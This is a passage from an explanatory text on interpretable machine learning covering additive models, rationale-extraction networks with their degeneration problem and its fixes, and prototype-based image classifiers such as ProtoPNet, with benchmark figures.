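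Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on 9,847 of these patients. Its asthma graph showed the same reduction in risk, and they could correct it by deleting the graph or redrawing it by hand. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. On 4,352 other patients, the readable model did at least as well as the alternatives, though the differences were small. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

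The asthma graph could not show why asthmatics died less often, since it would have looked the same if asthma protected people from pneumonia. The explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated these patients. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspect a similar cause. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, which might reflect retirement or a change in how doctors treat the very old. The jumps might also come from overfitting or from other features that change with age. A GAM with smoother curves missed such details and was less accurate, so some of them are probably real.

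Better data on asthma would have to include patients who didn't receive the aggressive treatment, but collecting it would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML*. The corrected graph therefore has to come from medical judgement. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't help, because they received the same treatment, and the correction would probably make the predictions for them slightly worse.

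Whether the graph needs correcting depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, but a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to admit changes that care.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like these instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, she writes, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which 10% of cases to distrust.

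An explanation can also predict a model's outputs from the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple imitation, or surrogate, to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The surrogate depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

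She objects to COMPAS on practical grounds because it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS.

The claim that separate explanations must be wrong applies to explanations meant to reproduce a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "deleting this word lowers the score by 0.8", can be exactly true without reproducing the model.

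Explanations from large additive models also need shortening before people can use them. Caruana and colleagues trained a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For a patient with a 93% predicted probability of returning, they showed the six largest contributions, all from drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. These contributions add up to 1.54 in log-odds, less than a third of the roughly 4.9 needed to go from the average risk of 8.9% to 93%. Each number is exact, but a doctor who reads only those six has a very incomplete explanation. Unlike with a black box, the doctor can still check the other terms.

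### The price in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, complex models often do not differ significantly in accuracy from simple ones such as logistic regression.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a demanding test of this, comparing 16 models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than the model's own.

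| Model | Kind | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Error of best method, compared with tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 7.8% lower |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 9.0% lower |
| TabPFNv2 | foundation model | 1317 | 1346 | 10.4% lower |
| EBM | additive | 1202 | 1236 | 15.0% lower |
| Random forest | many averaged trees | 1000 | 1150 | 15.9% lower |
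| Linear or logistic regression | additive, straight lines | 856 | 882 | 31.4% lower |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform equally well. Tuning helps LightGBM far more, and a tuned CatBoost would beat a tuned EBM on about four datasets in five. But Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much. If a tuned EBM has an AUC of 0.900, a model with 15% lower error (1 − AUC) has an AUC of 0.915. Whether that difference matters depends on the decision the model is used for. The much larger gap for linear and logistic regression is evidence against Rudin's claim about the simplest models.

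TabPFNv2 is a foundation model for tabular data, pretrained to make predictions on a new dataset from the examples in it. Its rating in the table is too low because it could run on only 33 of the datasets, and Erickson and colleagues used results from a default random forest for the rest. On those 33 it led by a large margin. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and found that GAMs were competitive with neural networks, particularly on smaller datasets. But the new foundation models are also strongest on small datasets, so GAMs may be losing that advantage.

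In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat better result for additive models. Their version, which includes pairs of features, ranked 11th of 29 models on 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on 200 classification datasets, without tuning. They also tested it on regions of the data deliberately left out of training. Across 22 datasets, its R² (the share of variation a model explains) fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's. Two datasets account for more than half of that advantage, and the median advantage is only about 0.12, but the additive model's R² fell less on 18 of the 22.

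Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead and most methods' results overlapped, so a developer could often choose the model that was easiest to read.

These benchmarks don't test all of Rudin's argument, because they keep the data fixed. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while readable models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. An average over many datasets also can't establish how much accuracy a particular hospital or lender would lose by using a readable model. The hospital or lender can measure this by training both kinds of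 model on its own data.

### Text and images

An additive model needs features that mean the same thing in every case. Age does, but a pixel may be part of a bird in one photograph and part of the sky in another. A GAM with one curve per pixel would predict badly, and its explanation, though exact, would be useless to a reader.

Words are better features than pixels, but they depend heavily on each other. The invented classifier from earlier gave "not" a negative score of 0.6, "good" 0.1 and "not good" 0.9. An additive model that matched the single-word scores would give "not good" only 0.14. A pair term of about +4.0 in log-odds would correct this, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many phrases depend on three or more words.

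Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks developers can still build some interpretability into the models. One way is to have a network learn concepts and then add up their contributions, though the sum explains only the last step. TabArena excluded data extracted from text and images, so its results are not evidence for or against deep learning's advantages for images.

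### Different explanations for the same predictions

Correlated features can trade credit. Suppose that two kidney tests, urea and creatinine, are always either both normal or both high in the training data, and that a high result on both adds 0.6 to the log-odds of death. These three invented models fit such data equally well:

| Model | High urea | High creatinine | Both high | Only urea high |
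|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| C | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

Each explanation describes its own model exactly, but the explanations disagree about which test matters. We can't use accuracy to choose between the models until a patient has a high result on only one test. An EBM will tend towards model B because it learns in tiny steps, alternating between features. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that both tests matter. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of other features correlated with it.

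This matters when someone acts on individual terms. If a lender's model splits the effect of debt among three similar measures, each may rank below a less important reason and be left out of the refusal notice. Deleting the asthma graph from the pneumonia model may leave part of the problem, since the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease could capture some of the same effect.

Leaving out an interaction can also distort the curves. Without the term for age and cancer together, the pneumonia model would have to use the same age curve for everyone and would understate the risk for young cancer patients. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did worse with only single-feature curves. In early experiments they also tried three-feature terms, but these took a lot of computation and brought no significant improvement.

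*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well an explanation captures what the model learned. The curves of a GAM have perfect descriptive accuracy even where there are no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that it was normal or that nobody measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model's heart-rate curve continues through that range. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's actual heart rate of 80, the model would add whatever value the curve has at 80.

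## Models that select part of the input and predict from it alone

Additive models struggle with text because the meaning of a word depends so much on the words around it. Another way to build the explanation into the model is to keep a complicated predicting network but restrict its input. One network, the generator, selects a few words of a text, called the rationale, and another, the predictor, predicts the answer from those words alone. Readers can see which words the predictor received, but not how it combined them.

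### How the two networks learn together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They tested it on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). The model learns to predict a rating from the text as follows:

1. The generator reads the whole review and gives every word a probability of selection.
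2. It draws a mask from these probabilities, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word.
3. The predictor receives only the words marked 1 and predicts the rating.
4. Training compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating and adjusts both networks.

The ratings are task labels, and nobody marks any words. But if accuracy were all that counted, the generator could select the whole review. Lei and colleagues therefore add penalties for length and for scattered words. For a review with rating y, the cost of a mask z is:

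- cost = (prediction from the selected words − y)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the mask selects word t and 0 if it doesn't, so Σ zₜ is the number of selected words. The last sum counts the places where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. Training minimises the average of this objective over all the reviews and all the masks the generator might draw.

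In "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", a mask that selects the last two words has one switch, while a mask that selects "film" and "horrendous" has three. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, typical of the values in the beer experiments, the penalties are 0.0012 and 0.0024. A phrase therefore has a lower penalty than the same number of scattered words.

In 994 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences describe which aspect of the beer. Of the words that the generator selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words chosen by attention weights. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. These results show that the generator usually selected words about the right aspect, but not that each selected word affected the rating. The results also depended on the training data. Ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average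 correlation of 0.635, so praise of the smell helps to predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training on reviews in which the ratings diverged.

### Learning from yes-or-no choices

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would affect the error. But a mask can't change by a tiny amount, because a word is either in or out. Lei and colleagues get around this by sampling. They draw a few masks, work out the cost of each, and estimate the gradient for the generator as:

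- gradient = average of (cost of the mask × gradient of the log-probability of drawing that mask)

Suppose the generator selects "horrendous" with a probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.05 with the word and 0.30 without it (these numbers are invented). The derivative of the mask's log-probability with respect to the generator's score for the word is 0.5 if the mask includes the word and −0.5 if not. Multiplying each cost by its derivative gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and 0.30 × −0.5 = −0.15, which average −0.0625. Training moves against the gradient, so it correctly raises the score for the word that lowers the cost.

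But if a training step draws only the mask with the word, the estimate is +0.025 and the word's score falls even though the word is useful. Such errors average out over many steps, but they make training erratic. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of this model on short sentences from film reviews with five random seeds. Its F1 score for predicting sentiment ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

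Most later systems use the Gumbel-softmax instead, which Dai and Goebel (2026) set out in *Learn from A Rationalist*. The generator gives each word one score for selecting it and another for leaving it out, and adds random noise to both. It then turns the noisy scores a and b into a number between 0 and 1:

- soft choice = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

The mask rounds this number to 0 or 1, so the predictor still receives a whole word or nothing. When training computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and treats the mask as the soft choice. The temperature τ controls how far the soft choice is from the mask. If a is 1.0 and b is 0.5, the soft choice is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but low ones bring the soft choice closer to the mask, so Dai and Goebel start at 5 and gradually lower the temperature to 0.1.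 The approximation affects only training, so a finished model's mask records exactly which words the predictor received.

### What the guarantee covers

If the mask stays the same, changing the unselected words cannot alter the prediction at all, however complicated the predictor is. Attention weights provide no comparable guarantee. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" and take it to mean that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

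An unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which other words reach the predictor, because the generator computes the mask from the whole text. Suppose a lender's model reads written applications. The generator could select a sentence about income if the applicant is a man and a sentence about debts if the applicant is a woman. The applicant's sex would then affect who gets a loan without ever appearing in a rationale. To rule this out, the lender would at least have to hide the applicant's sex from the generator as well as from the predictor.

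A mask can reveal the answer through the position of a single selected word. The average beer review has about 145 words, so that word could be in any of about 145 positions, and encoding a yes-or-no answer takes only two. Some predictors also receive the positions. Dai and Goebel, for example, replace unselected words with zeros and then add information about each word's position, so the predictor also receives the pattern of gaps.

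### How a full stop can predict a good review

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give an extreme example. The generator works out the answer from the full text, then selects the first word if the answer is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor only has to learn which position goes with which answer. Accuracy is perfect and the rationale is a single word, but it explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. It is also commonly called collusion, though it doesn't require either network to have anything like an intention.

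Liu and colleagues report a case in which a review described a beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey" and the model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, but the whole rationale was a full stop. They say they cherry-picked this example, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Invented numbers can illustrate their account of the cause. Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and every one contains a full stop. Early in training, the generator happens to select just the full stop in 300 of the positive reviews and 100 of the negative ones. Of the rationales that consist of a full stop, 75% come from positive reviews. The predictor therefore learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. The generator can then lower its loss by selecting the full stop in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, which strengthens the pattern the predictor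 learns. The generator's choices created this correlation, since the full stop has nothing to do with the rating in the original data.

Yu and colleagues suspected similar signalling in a model that tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a positive rating and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the whole input. A model that selected phrases such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing" reached 80.4%, so colour was probably not the best evidence available, although it may be real evidence if drinkers prefer some colours.

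The danger is probably greater when there are only two possible answers, because a simple code can then convey the answer. When Yu and colleagues repeated the original task of predicting a rating on a continuous scale, 90.1% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 86.1% when the model only had to classify the rating as positive or negative.

### Predicting from random fragments

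Liu and colleagues tested how well a predictor could learn from words that should contain little information about the label. They trained a generator only to select about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor, so the selection was effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge the beer's aroma reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on the full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained hardly any sentiment and that the first predictor had reached 95% by learning meaningless patterns.

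The 58% is weaker evidence than it looks because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. A model can fail on damaged inputs that still contain plenty of useful information, as the ROAR experiments showed for photographs. In a similar test by Yu and colleagues, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words correctly judged the appearance of beers in 65.7% of new reviews, so random fragments do contain some sentiment. The stronger evidence is that the 95% predictor did badly on reviews outside the training set, because it had learned patterns that worked only for the reviews it trained on.

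The experiment shows that a predictor can fit the training labels from fragments with little meaning. It doesn't strictly demonstrate collusion, because the generator was trained without the labels. But in ordinary training, a generator that starts out selecting such fragments would get good feedback, so its selections would change little.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had raised a related objection to methods that train one selector network to pick the important features of any input, which avoids a separate search for each explanation. Well-known examples are L2X and INVASE, which train the selector together with a predictor. Jethani and colleagues show that this joint training lets the selector encode the prediction in its choice of features, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't prove that the features matter.

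Their remedy, EVAL-X, judges the selected features with a separate predictor, trained to estimate the probability of each answer from *any* subset of the input. It can be trained on reviews with random words hidden. Because no generator chooses the words, a lone full stop is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and the predictor should give each answer a probability of 50% when it sees only that. A code that works only between one generator and the predictor trained with it would therefore score no better than guessing. A related method, REAL-X, uses a predictor like EVAL-X's to train the selector itself. Jethani and colleagues report advantages for REAL-X in quantitative tests and in evaluations by radiologists.

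EVAL-X is a sounder version of the comparison behind the 58% because it trains the judging predictor on incomplete inputs. The predictor still can't train on every subset of words, since a 145-word review has more than 10⁴³ subsets, so its estimate for an unusual selection could be wrong.

### Training against an attacker

To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose adding a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from the review but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to answer 50% positive and 50% negative on whatever the attacker selected. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks, so the predictor keeps unlearning the meaningless signals that the attacker finds.

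But many reviews contain both praise and criticism, so an attacker could also select a word of praise from a negative review. Training the predictor to treat "delicious" as uninformative would be harmful. Liu and colleagues reply that words of praise are more common in positive reviews. In the worst case, half of the selections of "delicious" would come from the generator, with a target of 100% positive, and half from the attacker, with a target of 50%. The predictor would then predict 75%, which is still clearly positive.

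On ratings of a beer's appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, the attacker raised the F1 score against human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. F1 improved by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine combinations of aspect and length tested on the beer reviews. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be noise, but the overall pattern probably isn't.

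F1 here measures plausibility, because it compares the model's selection with the words people highlighted. People highlighted about 18% of the words in these reviews, so a selection of 10% would score only about 71 even if every word in it was highlighted. A model that selects full stops will score badly, so F1 can help detect that something is wrong. A high score is less informative, because the generator could select every highlighted phrase and add a comma whenever the answer is negative, and F1 would hardly change.

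Liu and colleagues also found that the attacker reversed the predictions of ordinary models very often, but those of predictors trained to resist it only about half the time. They infer that ordinary predictors rely on meaningless patterns. However, some of the successful attacks may have selected real praise from a negative review, and the success rate doesn't distinguish these from attacks that used meaningless patterns. The paper's proof that a suitable attacker always exists assumes an attacker that can compute any function, which no trained network can.

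### Checking the words left out

Yu and colleagues instead add a second predictor, the complement predictor, which predicts the answer from the words outside the rationale. The generator is penalised unless the complement predictor's error exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin. If the rationale for a positive review is a single full stop, all the praise is still in the unselected text, so the complement predictor does well and the generator is penalised. In effect, this trains the model for comprehensiveness.

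They also tested an "introspective" generator, which first predicts the answer from the full text and then uses both the text and that answer to select words. The table shows results on short descriptions of a beer's appearance, with rationales of about eight words. A good model has a high figure in the middle column and a low one in the right column.

| Model | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the unselected words |
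|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Generator and predictor | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective generator and predictor | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective generator's rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, almost matching the 87.1% of a classifier that read everything. Yet the words it left out were even more informative than those left out by random selection. Rationales that miss so much of the evidence and still give such high accuracy very likely contain a code. Adding the complement predictor largely fixed this, but it made little difference to the ordinary generator. Even with the best models, the words left out were enough for about 73% accuracy, compared with around 50% for guessing, perhaps because eight words are too few to hold all the evidence.

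Yu and colleagues prove that a short selection that contains the evidence and leaves too little behind to predict the label well is an optimal solution of their training problem. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a selection. It also doesn't rule out selections that encode the label, because a generator can meet every condition by selecting all the praise in a review plus a comma that signals the label. The complement predictor only checks for evidence missing from the rationale, so it doesn't detect a signal hidden inside it.

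### Training the parts separately

FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, prevents the two networks from adapting to each other by training them separately. It first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores each word by that classifier's attention or gradients. It then keeps only the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and trains a new classifier on these extracts. The new classifier's predictions depend only on the extracts, even if the scores explain the first classifier badly.

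This table compares the best version of each method. The scores are F1 for predicting the task label, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
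| Questions that need several sentences | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH did better on four of the five tasks and was usually more stable. Its scores on the short sentences ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82 across random seeds. On the clinical trials and the long reviews, FRESH kept the same share of the text as joint training did, but its scores fell much less, so most of the loss under joint training must come from the difficulty of the training.

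Separate training removes the feedback that reinforces a chance correlation between the selected words and the label until the selection encodes the label, but the selection can still reveal something about the label. The first classifier read the whole text and learned from the labels, so if its attention happens to fall on nouns in negative reviews and adjectives in positive ones, the final classifier can learn to use that difference. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why it selected a particular extract, and that they don't clearly understand how the final classifier uses it.

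A less drastic option is to make the generator and predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations. This is meant to reduce overfitting to meaningless fragments, because the shared weights must also represent full texts. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, FR, which uses a shared encoder, beat ordinary joint training on F1 in seven of nine beer settings. Sharing an encoder apparently didn't solve the whole problem, since adding the attacker to FR improved F1 in all nine settings, for example from 50.8 to 57.7 for appearance at 10%.

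According to Liu and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues argued in 2022, on philosophical and experimental grounds, that degeneration is more complex than researchers had assumed and that some of the earlier repairs aren't guaranteed to prevent it. Liu's team replies that those repairs left the cause largely unexplored, and that it lies in the correlation created by the generator's selection. Finding the cause is progress, but the attacker isn't guaranteed to prevent degeneration either.

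### A decision made before the predictor runs

Now suppose the rationale contains no code, only words that really are evidence. For example, a review has five compliments and one complaint, and the generator selects only the word "awful". Any reasonable predictor will answer "negative", and EVAL-X would not flag the rationale, since "awful" does suggest a bad review. But the generator has in effect already determined the answer by selecting the one word that supports it. The rationale explains the predictor's small part in the decision, but not how the generator came to select the complaint over the five compliments.

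The generator can work out the answer itself and then select words that convey it to the predictor. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) calls this problem the dominant selector and credits the objection to a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Training rewards the generator for words that lead the predictor to the right answer, even if those words don't show how the whole model reached it. The introspective generator makes the problem explicit, because it has an answer before it selects any words. Better training may not remove the problem, because a generator good enough to find the evidence in a text can probably also judge which answer the evidence supports.

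Brinner and Zarrieß respond with a single model that predicts the answer from the full text and also gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. To train the masks, they blend each word with an uninformative filler according to its mask value and run the result through the same model. The goal is for the kept words to produce the right answer without the rest of the text also producing it. The classification part never trains on these altered texts, so it can't learn a code, and the restriction to a few words can't reduce its accuracy.

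This approach cannot guarantee that the words outside the rationale had no effect on the prediction, because the model used the whole text. The mask is only an estimate of which words mattered, much like a mask that a post-hoc method finds for a finished model. The estimate also depends on how a classifier trained on complete texts responds to blended ones, which brings back the problem of damaged inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß claim that their rationales are faithful because they explain the classification instead of dictating it. That removes one source of unfaithfulness, but only experiments can show whether the masks are accurate.

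### How to score a rationale

Dai and Goebel keep the two-network design and try to improve it for small models, which lose the most accuracy when they receive only part of the input. They train the small model to match the selection probabilities and predictions of a larger model of the same design, as well as the task labels. On CIFAR-10 images, with 15% of each image selected, this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 79.7% to 93.6%. On film reviews, with 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2%.

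The experiments measured only accuracy, and a small model could learn a teacher's code as easily as its evidence. Dai and Goebel argue that imitating a teacher limits the student's ability to form its own codes. But they concede that the design remains vulnerable to covert signals, and their safeguard works only if someone has already validated the teacher.

They defend accuracy as the more objective measure, because human highlights can penalise a faithful rationale. If a model diagnoses cancer partly from the name of the hospital, the rationale should contain the name, even though no doctor would highlight it. Liu and colleagues reject accuracy because a predictor can score well with meaningless selections. Both criticisms are right, and neither measure distinguishes the hospital's name, which is a bad reason that the model really uses, from the full stop, which is only a signal from one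 network to another. Both selections overlap poorly with human highlights but allow accurate predictions. EVAL-X should be able to separate them, because the hospital's name predicts the diagnosis in the data however it is selected.

People can also take the predictor's place, since they don't know any code the networks have learned to share. Jain and colleagues showed crowdworkers only the selected passages from 100 long film reviews. The workers identified the sentiment correctly 92% of the time with passages from FRESH, 88% with those from joint training, 84% with random passages and 99% with human highlights. On the questions that need several sentences, they were correct 69% of the time with FRESH, 57% with joint training, 65% with random passages and 87% with human highlights. Readers could clearly make some sense of the passages from FRESH, but on this harder task those passages were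 barely more useful than random ones, and the passages from joint training were less useful than random ones.

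## Networks that compare with learned examples or add up local evidence

Some image networks show how they combine evidence into a prediction, unlike models that select words. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, and B-cos networks divide their output exactly among the pixels.

### From a photograph to a species

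Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". They wanted it to identify birds roughly as an ornithologist might, by noticing that this head looks like the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. They trained it on the 200 species in the CUB photographs. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called features.
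2. The model stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is also a list of features, meant to stand for something like a head or a wing.
3. The model measures the distance between each prototype and every cell, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

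The similarity between a cell and a prototype at distance d is:

- similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the features nearly match and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Here is an invented example with two species, one prototype for each, three cells and ε = 0.0001.

| Prototype | d² to head | d² to wing | d² to branch | Highest similarity |
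|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.04 |
| Sparrow's head | 0.80 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.81 |

At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The woodpecker's total is 3.04 − 0.5 × 0.81 = 2.64, and the sparrow's is 0.81 − 0.5 × 3.04 = −0.71, which gives the woodpecker a probability of 97%. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards 0, so that the model relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it isn't a sparrow". With those weights at 0, the woodpecker's probability would be 90%.

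The explanation displays each prototype next to the matching part of the new photograph, with its score. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet scored the head 6.499 and the wing 4.392. The model adds up these same scores, so this part of the explanation is exact. But the features come from an ordinary deep network, and the explanation doesn't show why two lists of features are close.

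### Tying prototypes to real photographs

During the first stage of training, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any photograph. Training adjusts the prototypes and the image network to predict the right species. The loss also includes two other terms. One decreases when each photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own species, and the other decreases when the cells are far from the prototypes of other species.

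Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the features of the nearest cell in any training photograph of the same species, a step they call projection. Because each prototype now exactly matches a real cell, the model can display a real photograph instead of a reconstruction. They prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, predictions that were correct and confident enough beforehand don't change. Finally, they refit the weights and keep everything else fixed.

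The only labels in this process are species names, and nobody marks heads or wings. However, Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs using boxes that people had drawn around the birds. The boxes keep most of the background out of the explanation, though they don't show which parts of a bird matter. Three versions of ProtoPNet were 72.7% to 75.7% accurate on uncropped photographs, 4 to 6 percentage points below the same designs on cropped ones.

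On the cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy depended on the underlying image network. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points with ResNet-152 (78.0% against 81.5%) but rose by 2.9 with VGG-19 (78.0% against 75.1%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave readers three times as many prototypes to read.

### Similar features and similar appearance

The explanation "this looks like that" is useful only if patches that are close in feature space also look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both this and the converse, whether patches that look alike to people are close in feature space.

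They first tried to make ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a bird's head, and used an algorithm to search for noise that would move the prototype's best match elsewhere, for example to the stomach. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to see. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. These rates are somewhat generous, because an attack counted as a success if any of the top five prototypes moved anywhere else.

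Noise can be designed to fool almost any image network, so this result alone doesn't mean that ProtoPNet's explanations mislead people in normal use. Training on noisy images cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 20 points.

The other experiment is more worrying because nobody designed the noise to fool the model. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which people hardly notice at this size, to all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species. In the examples they present, a compressed test photograph's prototype scores dropped sharply when they removed the compression, although the two versions look alike and should match the same prototypes about equally well.

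With a ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression as the training ones, and 44.8% when no test photographs were compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training photographs, where accuracy must have fallen by about 70 points. The model was relying heavily on traces of compression while its explanations showed heads and wings. A model trained on hospital scans could have the same problem if most of the scans of sick patients came from one machine.

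Randomly compressing half the training images, regardless of species, made the scores much more stable and brought accuracy on ordinary photographs back to 76.3%. This remedy works only if the developer already suspects compression. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes the more general remedy of adding an explanation to each prototype. The method changes properties such as hue, texture or shape in an image and measures how much the similarity score changes. A reader could then learn that a match depends on colour, but a property the method doesn't test, such as compression, could still go unnoticed.

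### Where the match is

ProtoPNet computes its scores on a 7 × 7 grid, then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest scores. This assumes that the features in a cell describe only the pixels underneath it. But in a deep network, a cell's features can depend on much or even all of the photograph.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each test photograph, an algorithm tried to lower the best-matching prototype's score by altering only the pixels outside its box. If the box contained everything that produced the score, the score would stay the same. It fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Because the algorithm looked for the most damaging changes, these figures show how much the surroundings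 can affect a score, not how much they normally do.

Their repair changes the training so that the model processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region hidden, and is penalized if the similarities differ. They also cover random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. Together these changes cut the fall in the score to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. The second pass made training about 40% slower. For another prototype model, ProtoPool, the repair only reduced the fall from 11.2% to 8.4%.

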